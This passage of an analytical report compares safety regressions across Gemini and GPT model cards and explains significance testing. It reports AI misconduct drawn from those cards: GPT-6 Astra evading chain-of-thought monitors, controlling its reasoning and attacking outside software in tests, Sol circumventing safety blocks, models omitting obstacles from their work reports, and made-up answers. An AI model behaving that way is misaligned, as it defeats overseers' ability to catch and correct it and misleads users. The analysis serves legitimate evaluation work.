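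According to Google, reviewers read the answers that the automated tests had flagged, looking for "egregious or dangerous material". They concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the grader had marked as violations, or real violations that were not egregious. The real violations came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

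Google doesn't say how many cases each explanation covers. If false positives made up half of the 8.7-point rise, the true regression would be about 4.4 points, and if they made up a tenth, it would be about 7.8. Mild violations would make the regression less serious but no smaller. The grader will also have made mistakes about 2.0 Flash, so its mistakes can explain the rise only if it made more of them about 2.5 Flash. That is plausible if 2.5 Flash writes more fiction with hateful characters, since a grader can easily confuse a character's views with the story's.

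The violations were concentrated in creative writing, which looks more like a changed boundary or policy than a general loss of judgement. But Google's policy forbids hate speech and sexually explicit content, and the card doesn't mention any new exception for fiction. Google counted these answers as violations under its own rules and then judged them tolerable.

Google also relied on what it calls assurance evaluations, which are run by evaluators outside the development team. They keep their prompts from the developers so that nobody can train the model to pass the tests. On content policy, including child safety, 2.5 Flash showed "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed data from these evaluations and made the release decision.

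The two sets of tests could disagree without either being wrong. If the hidden prompts are mostly clear cases, such as requests for abuse material or instructions for violence, both models might refuse nearly all of them, and a loosening around suggestive fiction wouldn't show up in the results. "Similar" could also cover a difference of several points. Google gives no figures for these evaluations, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right or how far the hidden tests offset the published ones.

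The card's separate entry for known safety limitations covers only tone, not the higher violation rates. Google warns there that the model can sound "preachy", although tone had improved by 12.7 points.

### What the missing starting rates hide

The 2.5 Flash card, like the one for 3.5 Flash, gives no starting rates. For four possible violation rates of 2.0 Flash, the final version's rates would be:

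| Starting rate (2.0 Flash) | 2.5 Flash on text | 2.5 Flash on images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.7% (5.4 times as high) | 14.9% (7.5 times) |
| 5% | 13.7% (2.7 times) | 17.9% (3.6 times) |
| 15% | 23.7% (1.6 times) | 27.9% (1.9 times) |
| 30% | 38.7% (1.3 times) | 42.9% (1.4 times) |

Every row of the table has the same number of additional violations per 1,000 test prompts, 87 on text and 129 on images. At the top, the older model almost always kept to the policy, and the new one is much less reliable. The prompts at the bottom are so hard that the older model already failed on almost a third of them, and the new one fails somewhat more often.

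The differences do set limits on the actual scores. A violation rate can't be lower than zero, so the automated grader must have found that the final version broke policy on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts. If the instruction-following score is a percentage of prompts, 2.0 Flash can't have scored above 66.5%, because a gain of 33.5 points can't take the score past 100%. That would mean Google had a real problem with instruction following to fix.

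Google doesn't describe the prompts either. If it chose difficult ones, as OpenAI does, readers could infer little about ordinary use from the one-in-eight rate. The card doesn't give the number of prompts or any margin of error. The text and image differences are probably too large to be chance on any test of reasonable size. The multilingual rise of 1.55 points could easily be chance with a few hundred prompts, though not with ten thousand.

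### Flash-Lite gained as much and lost less

A month later, Google released a smaller model with a similar aim. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) compares the new model with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both with thinking on, when the model reasons before it answers, and with thinking off.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +1.2 | +3.7 |
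| Multilingual safety | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Image-to-text safety | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Tone | +6.2 | +9.9 |
| Instruction following | +29.7 | +32.0 |

Instruction following improved almost as much in 2.5 Flash-Lite as it had in 2.5 Flash, but text violations rose by less than half as much, and image violations fell. A gain of about 30 points in instruction following can therefore come without violations rising 9 points on text and 13 on images. The comparison is imperfect because the baselines differ. If 2.0 Flash-Lite broke policy more often than 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite had less room to get worse.

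Safety results also depend on whether thinking is switched on. In the same model, turning it on raised text violations by 2.5 points and lowered image violations by 5.2 points. Developers can also switch thinking on or off in 2.5 Flash, but Google doesn't state in its safety table which mode it tested. A business using the other mode could get noticeably different results.

Google defended Flash-Lite in the same words it had used for 2.5 Flash, including the example of historical fiction. Reviewers may well have found the same pattern in both models, but the identical wording makes it hard to tell what they found in each.

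### Whether safety recovered

The losses of 2.5 Flash became the starting point for its successor. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), published that December, the baseline is 2.5 Flash and no longer 2.0 Flash. Four more Flash models followed in 2026, documented in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), in the July card for 3.6 Flash, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Each compares the new model with the one immediately before it. The changes, in percentage points, are:

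| Model | Date | Text | Multilingual | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

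On text, the five changes add up to a fall of about 7.6 points, compared with the 8.7-point rise in 2.5 Flash, which suggests that text safety has recovered most of the loss. The recovery took about a year, and 3 Flash, the direct successor, made up only about a third of the loss. The sum is rough because Google revises its tests between cards and warns readers not to compare figures across them. Each row compares two models, but a point in one row may not equal a point in another.

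On images, the same sum suggests almost no recovery, with a fall of only 2.3 points against a rise of 12.9, but all four 2026 cards report no change. If these models still broke policy on a tenth of the image prompts, small random differences would normally appear between releases. Four zeros in a row are easier to explain if the models now hardly ever fail the test, either because image safety has recovered or because the test has become too easy to detect a difference. Google could resolve this by publishing a single violation rate.

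The smaller Flash-Lite line seems to have improved as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reports that the model outperforms 2.5 Flash-Lite on safety and tone while keeping unjustified refusals low.

Gemini 3 Flash is the most informative of these releases about whether the trade was necessary. Violations fell on text and images, the multilingual rate hardly moved, and unjustified refusals fell by 10.4 points. Google built 3 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, and a greater ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones would explain why violations and unjustified refusals fell together. So the regression in 2.5 Flash may have been partly due to timing. Google could loosen the model's behaviour in spring 2025, but it took until December to release a Flash model that was both less restrictive and safer than 2.5 Flash.

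### From instruction following to unjustified refusals

Google justified the regression in 2.5 Flash by pointing to improved instruction following, then dropped the instruction-following row from the table, so readers can't use it to check whether later models kept the gain. Since 3 Flash, the table has had a row for unjustified refusals, Google's name for over-refusals.

A plus in the new row means more wrongful refusals, as the row's title implies. Google's description of the test as measuring the "model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe" would instead make a plus an improvement. Google doesn't say which reading is right in the 3 Flash or 3.5 Flash card, although both mark improvements and regressions in different colours. It added the words "Lower is better" in the 3.6 Flash card and included them in the next two.

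The older cards fit this reading. Google DeepMind labels the +0.8 for 3.5 Flash "non-egregious", a label it uses elsewhere for results that got worse. If positive numbers mean worse results, the −10.4 for 3 Flash is a large improvement, which is consistent with Google's summary that the model kept unjustified refusals low.

Unjustified refusals are a better measure of the trade than instruction following, because a model can get better at following instructions for reasons unrelated to refusing, such as sticking to a requested length or format. The new row measures the specific harm that a looser model should reduce. The 2.5 Flash card doesn't include that row, so the published tables don't show how many unjustified refusals Google removed in exchange for the additional violations.

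Since 3 Flash, the trade-off has reversed. Unjustified refusals have risen with every release, by about 3 points in total, while text violations have fallen by about 4.5. Each rise was small and could be chance, but four in a row suggest the models are becoming slightly more cautious. Google described refusals as low in all four cards. In the July card, Google DeepMind also reported that it had trained 3.6 Flash to minimise refusals for beneficial uses, even though the model scored 0.25 points worse than its predecessor on unjustified refusals.

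Gemini 3.7 Flash got slightly worse on both measures. Text violations rose by 1.17 points and unjustified refusals by 0.84. If these changes are real, they are a small loss of quality. Google DeepMind says the model performs similarly to 3.6 Flash, which is a fair description of differences this small.

### The newest models

The largest regression since 2.5 Flash is in the September 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model broke policy 5.4 points more often than 3.7 Flash in the multilingual tests, while its text result improved by 0.4 points. Google DeepMind wrote in the summary that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". In July, it had described a multilingual gain of about the same size, 5.45 points, as one of the ways 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor.

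Whether the loss is slight again depends on the starting rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash must break policy on at least 5.4% of the multilingual prompts, because the rate rose by 5.4 points. Google doesn't list the languages it tested or give separate results for them, so the rise could be spread evenly or be much larger in a few languages. Wrongful refusals also rose, by 1.1 points, whereas the regression in 2.5 Flash came with a reported reduction in them. Google presents 3.8 Flash as an advance in software engineering and office work, and users who write in other languages may value those gains, but the card doesn't explain why they would require weaker multilingual safety.

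By this point Google had also shortened its explanation of such losses. From 3 Flash onwards, it has stated in every card that manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, without naming the kinds of content involved. This sentence appears even in the 3.5 Flash card, where none of the safety scores got worse. It is reasonable to treat it as standard text, and as weaker evidence than Google's more specific explanation for 2.5 Flash.

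The later cards also replace the assurance evaluations with red teaming by specialists outside the development team. Google reports that these specialists found "similar or improved" content safety in 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 Flash, and that the model met its launch thresholds for child safety. Google doesn't mention hidden prompt sets in these cards, give results by language or publish the thresholds.

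Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, seems to have reversed the recent losses. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that its scores for safety, tone and refusals all improved. Along with a 14-page card, Google published the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which has long chapters on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

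More documentation hasn't made the comparisons easier to follow. According to thezvi, Google compares Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, in a way that always puts Argon ahead. He finds the clearest example in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For forbidden content, he reports an improvement over 3.1 Pro, which doesn't show whether Argon is better or worse than 3.8 Flash.

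## Regressions reported in OpenAI's system cards

Unlike Google, OpenAI publishes a score for each model in each category of content, so readers can work out how often each model failed. Since November 2025, OpenAI has reported regressions on hate, gore, sexual content and self-harm in its system cards. In September 2026 it also reported a regression in how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour.

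Most of the scores are not_unsafe rates from the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI runs without filters. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 means violations rose from 3% to 9%.

If OpenAI built these tests around the baseline model's failures, that model starts at a disadvantage, and a new model that makes different mistakes should score higher even if it is no safer overall. In that case, a drop in the new model's score is harder to dismiss than a rise.

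### GPT-5.1 Instant and the choice of baseline

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 as a more conversational model that followed instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares it with two versions of GPT-5 Instant:

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
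| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Hate | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

The mental health test covers conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the November model's results on both as slight regressions from the October version. The violation rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental health test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional reliance test. These increases are small compared with the drop from August to October, so both rates are still far below the August version's.

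OpenAI also ran online A/B tests, which gave some users the new model and others the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October version on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI says the offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, so a model has to correct a conversation that has already gone wrong. The online tests reflect ordinary use, but bad replies are so rare there that a small experiment has wide error bars.

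Emotional reliance is the category where a trade of safety for helpfulness is most plausible. Results got worse in both kinds of test, and users might well become more attached to a more conversational model. But OpenAI doesn't link the worse results to the conversational style in the addendum, and its evidence can't separate the effect of the new style from that of everything else that changed.

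The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking also regressed on harassment, from 0.815 to 0.747, and on hate, from 0.883 to 0.839, while its mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684. OpenAI called the declines light regressions and said it was working on them. A month later GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.859 on harassment and 0.923 on hate, both higher than before the declines.

### GPT-5.2 Instant and the losses on hate and harassment

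The faster model went the other way. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, gives these scores for GPT-5.2 Instant and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 11.7% to 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 0.917 | 0.927 | 8.3% to 7.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.957 | 0.935 | 4.3% to 6.5% |
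| Illicit behaviour | 0.853 | 0.827 | 14.7% to 17.3% |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 16.4% to 23.0% |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 10.3% to 19.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 | 2.4% to 12.2% |

GPT-5.2 Instant's violation rate on hate nearly doubled, returning to about the level of GPT-5 Instant in October. In its commentary, OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.2 models generally do as well as their predecessors or better, and highlights gains on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. That summary fits GPT-5.2 Thinking, which improved in nearly every category, but it leaves out Instant's hate and harassment results, which appear only in the table.

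OpenAI investigated the jailbreak result and found that some of the failures were grader errors. The rest seemed to be a real regression on some illicit requests, which it promised to look into. Part of the drop may also come from a harder test. In December, OpenAI said it had removed the prompts that all its models had handled safely, which it hadn't mentioned in November. But the older Instant models have the same jailbreak scores as in the November addendum, 0.850 and 0.976, so OpenAI may have carried those scores over from an easier set.

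The only subject on which OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant refused less was sexualised text. OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT "intended to mitigate this behavior", so it apparently hadn't wanted the change. Its tests suggested no effect on other forbidden sexual content or on content involving minors. The model's score for sexual content still rose slightly, but its score for content involving minors fell by 2.2 points. OpenAI doesn't connect the larger drops in the model's hate and harassment scores to greater helpfulness in the card.

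OpenAI describes a conflict between helpfulness and safety in a deception test of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It took a set of questions about images, removed the images and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. According to OpenAI, the model had to choose between following the format and admitting that it couldn't answer, and it followed the format.

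This accounts for only part of the rise. With looser format requirements, which let the model say that the image was missing, made-up answers still rose from 34.1% to 54%. But on a sample of real traffic from before the release, deceptive answers fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Stricter instruction following seems to have caused more deception in an unusual situation, while the model became more honest in common ones.

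### GPT-5.5 Instant and the May repair

GPT-5.3 Instant, whose losses on sexual content OpenAI reported at its launch, became the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June. OpenAI gives scores for all four versions in its August card:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
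| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

At launch, GPT-5.5 Instant broke policy on 39.6% of the gore prompts, about twice GPT-5.3 Instant's 18.8%. On sexual content involving minors, the rate rose from 12.8% to 17.1%. Scores improved in both illicit categories, so performance did not decline in every category.

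The May update lowered the gore rate to 20.3% and the rate for sexual content involving minors to 0.9%. The illicit scores also rose again. The update reversed nearly all of the loss on gore, and more than all of the loss on sexual content involving minors, without reducing safety elsewhere. The launch scores therefore seem more like a result of unfinished work than a tradeoff needed for a better model.

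The table has no over-refusal scores, so it is unclear whether the fix made the model less helpful to users. The May version may judge requests for violent fiction more accurately, or it may refuse to help novelists whom the launch version would have helped.

### The August 2026 update to ChatGPT

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, with a slider for how much effort it puts into an answer. OpenAI compared both models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant:

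| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard prompts** | | | |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
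| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| **Simulated long conversations** | | | |
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

OpenAI reports three statistically significant regressions for Sol. The violation rate rose from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content, from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore, and from 3.3% to 9.9% for self-harm in simulated long conversations.

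In the simulated conversations, another model plays a user in distress and adapts to what Sol writes. A grader checks every reply, whereas the standard test checks only the last one, and the score is the share of replies that stay within policy. In a conversation with 20 replies from Sol, a violation rate of 9.9% means about two bad replies on average, compared with fewer than one for the older model. Sol's score on the standard self-harm test barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934, so the weakness seems to appear mainly in long exchanges with a persistent user.

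OpenAI treats the remaining scores as comparable, and some of the differences are probably noise. Every extremism score in the table is consistent with a test of 53 answers, and with a test that size, the fall from 0.943 to 0.906 is a change from three failures to five. But calling each new score comparable to the last can hide a decline over several versions. The score on sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 in May to 0.939 in June and 0.922 in August, and in this card OpenAI tested only the change from June to August.

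Alongside these losses, Sol brought large gains in accuracy. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to questions from clinicians, the length-adjusted score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 out of 100. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, it rose from 22.9 to 31.4. OpenAI also had a grading model with web access check answers for factual errors on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had complained of mistakes, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three.

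These gains benefit users, and errors in medical answers can also do harm. But OpenAI measured the gains against GPT-5.5 Instant as first released and the safety losses against the June version. The May and June updates may already have produced some of the improvement in accuracy, so the August update may have brought smaller gains than the reported figures.

The figures also don't show a trade-off between the gains and the losses. OpenAI reports the two in separate parts of the card and doesn't connect them. Better medical knowledge doesn't require more graphic sex or gore, and Luna improved on health and factual accuracy while scoring slightly higher than the June model on the safety tests for sexual content and gore. A more permissive approach to fiction could explain Sol's results in those two categories, and some adults would welcome it. But worse replies about self-harm don't seem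 to benefit any user.

OpenAI's response differed by category:

- **Sexual content:** it relies on ChatGPT's filter for graphic erotic material and its stricter limits for younger users.
- **Gore:** it restricts exposure for users it believes to be under 18. For adults it names no extra measure.
- **Self-harm in long conversations:** it relies on online experiments, in which it saw no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It says it will keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test disagree.

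The online result is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect an increase in rare bad replies, and OpenAI doesn't give the experiment's size with the result. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad reply about self-harm and the new model triples that rate. With 10,000 conversations on each model, OpenAI would expect one bad conversation with the old model and three with the new, a difference that chance could easily hide. With a million on each, it would expect 100 and 300 and could hardly miss the increase.

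On a new test of OpenAI's stricter rules for users under 18, Sol scored higher than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on gore (0.832 to 0.872) and slightly higher on sexual content (0.962 to 0.971), the same subjects where it had slipped with adults. OpenAI describes the differences as not statistically significant, including a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders, which suggests that the test is small.

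The regression on self-harm may also have been short-lived. Four weeks later, OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated-conversation tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the fall in monitorability

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a Pareto improvement in refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's visible reasoning and actions. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI has other models read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or going beyond what the user allowed.

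OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". To measure monitorability, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI checked the monitor's answers against the truth. The score reflects both the misbehaviour the monitor caught and the innocent behaviour it correctly cleared.

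The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether it saw the chain of thought alone or together with the actions. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out evidence the monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

OpenAI also tested how well models can control their written reasoning by asking them to follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought while solving a problem. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI regards this ability as an early warning, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection.

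#### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall among the release's seven main points, but OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that harm is prevented mainly by the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer and users intend, and that monitoring is an additional layer. OpenAI was confident in releasing Astra because it respected restrictions better than Sol did. OpenAI also said the worrying findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors. It extended its monitoring for misalignment to all external use in which Astra operates tools.

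Several results support the claim about restrictions. In one test, a safety check blocks the model's action. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, where the model meets a warning or an access error in its working environment, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and its monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's as seriously misaligned.

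The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains fewer signs of misbehaviour, the monitor would flag it less often even if it behaved no better. Part of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from the same regression that the fall is supposed to offset. The tests with blocked actions and warnings are less affected, since they are based on what the model tried to do.

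Astra also recognised tests more often, mentioning the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of replay runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had done so and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, though this method misses any suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested a near-final version, found such remarks in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

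The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found misbehaviour that OpenAI had not found in its own tests. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected the model's actions.

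OpenAI's argument still partly holds after these results. Astra probably respects clear restrictions better than Sol, which is a good reason to prefer it. But monitoring is most useful when the alignment tests have missed something. A better alignment score can mean that an overseer is less likely to need to catch the model misbehaving, but it can't replace the overseer's ability to do so.

#### The pledge and the possible trade

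OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", except where it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit. The pledge covers monitoring in general, which OpenAI says it might maintain by means other than reading the chain of thought, such as examining activity inside the model. The pledge therefore allows chain-of-thought monitorability to keep falling if OpenAI is satisfied with a substitute. OpenAI promised to publish more about its approach in the following months.

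The card contains no evidence that OpenAI traded monitorability for helpfulness. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that a change in the model's architecture isn't responsible. The increase in control coincides with a greater ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. A model that needs less written reasoning can be quicker and cheaper to run, which users value, so the loss of monitorability may be a by-product of a commercial benefit.

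OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement holds for the two refusal measures it plotted, but not if monitorability also counts as a safety measure. Astra is better than Sol on several measures but worse on monitorability.

### GPT-6.2 and the tighter refusal boundary

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope well enough, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This time the regression was in jailbreak resistance, one of GPT-6 Astra's strengths. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

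In the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that jailbreak resistance regressed in both models and that it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Here OpenAI gave up some helpfulness to recover safety. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look less risky, so one remedy is to refuse requests that look only moderately risky.

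The simplified picture of a risk score and a cut-off shows how this can increase errors. Suppose legitimate requests average 0, disguised harmful ones average 2, and the cut-off is 1. The model then refuses 15.9% of the legitimate requests and answers 15.9% of the harmful ones. If a new model is easier to fool and scores the disguised requests at 1.5 on average, it answers 30.9% of them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces that to 15.9%, but the model then refuses 30.9% of the legitimate requests. With a cut-off of 0.75, both error rates are 22.7%.

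| Average score of disguised harmful requests | Cut-off | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Because OpenAI moved the boundary only for high-risk requests, the extra refusals should mainly affect people who work on dangerous subjects, such as security researchers and biologists. According to thezvi, the adjustment "partly mitigated" the regression, so some of it remained in the released models, which could be anywhere from a small part to most of the original drop.

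The models improved in other ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These gains don't explain why either model became easier to jailbreak. A model trained to persist with long tasks might also be more willing to go along with a disguised harmful request, but that is a guess that OpenAI's figures don't test.

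Monitorability also fell again. OpenAI reports in the summary that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also reports that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, which makes it more important to check what a model tells its user against its reasoning and actions. The new fall came about ten weeks after OpenAI pledged not to accept further degradation beyond a limit. Whether it comes close to breaking that pledge depends on a figure that OpenAI had not specified in September.

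## Telling a real drop from noise or a changed test

OpenAI calls a new model's score comparable to the previous model's when the difference isn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The new model may still be worse, because a small test will often miss a real drop. A developer's choice of baseline, prompts and grader can also hide a regression, or make one appear where there is none.

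### Significance and non-inferiority

Suppose a developer gives 500 prompts to each of two models. The old model's safe completion rate is 97% and the new one's is 95%, so failures have risen from 15 to 25, or by two thirds. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the developer calculates its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the test with other prompts of the same kind:

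standard error = √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 500 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0124, or 1.24 points

The 2-point drop is about 1.6 times the standard error, a ratio called z. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because two equally safe models would show a gap that large by chance less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore truthfully report no statistically significant difference.

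The 95% confidence interval, the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is more informative. It runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 4.4 points, so the results are consistent with a new model that is slightly safer than the old one or one that breaks policy more than twice as often. If the true drop is 2 points, a test of this size has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. The developer would need about 1,500 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80%.

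A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that the new model's loss is within a non-inferiority margin set before testing. This margin is the largest loss at which the new model still counts as no worse. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the model in the example fails because the loss could be as large as 4.4 points. Failing doesn't prove that the new model is worse, only that the developer hasn't yet shown that the loss is within the margin.

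A developer using a significance test can more easily report no difference by testing on fewer prompts. A non-inferiority test creates the opposite incentive, because a developer whose new model is as safe as the old one needs many prompts to show it. If both models break policy on 3% of prompts, the developer needs about 4,600 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 1 percentage point.

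In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used the exact paired McNemar test, which can be more sensitive. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test counts only the prompts that exactly one model failed. Suppose that 12 of the old model's 15 failures are also among the new model's 25. Then the old model alone failed 3 prompts and the new model alone failed 13. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If the models shared only 5 failures, the split would be 10 to 20, and the probability would be about 10%. The difference between the same two scores can therefore be significant or not, depending on how many failures the models share, which OpenAI's table doesn't show.

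Even a paired test needs enough prompts to detect a real drop. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on hate fell from 0.904 to 0.827, so its violation rate rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. OpenAI called that result comparable but treated a smaller fall on sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, as significant. OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but the smallest test that could give both hate scores has 52, with failures rising from five to nine. If the test was that small, the rise could not have been significant. Even if the new model had repeated all five old failures and added four, all four changes would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

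Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If each of eight categories has a 5% chance of showing a significant change when nothing has changed, at least one will do so in about a third of releases. A developer can reduce both problems by publishing an interval for each category and testing the combined result.

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But a model may refuse one wording of a request and accept a close paraphrase, so its score on a test with one wording per request depends partly on which wording the test uses. Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo each refused just under 5% of a set of harmless prompts. About 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals were sharply inconsistent with its acceptance of very similar prompts, compared with 21% of Mistral Nemo's.

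Asking each question in several wordings averages out some of this luck, but it adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. If m is the number of answers per request and ρ is how strongly they agree, from 0 to 1, then:

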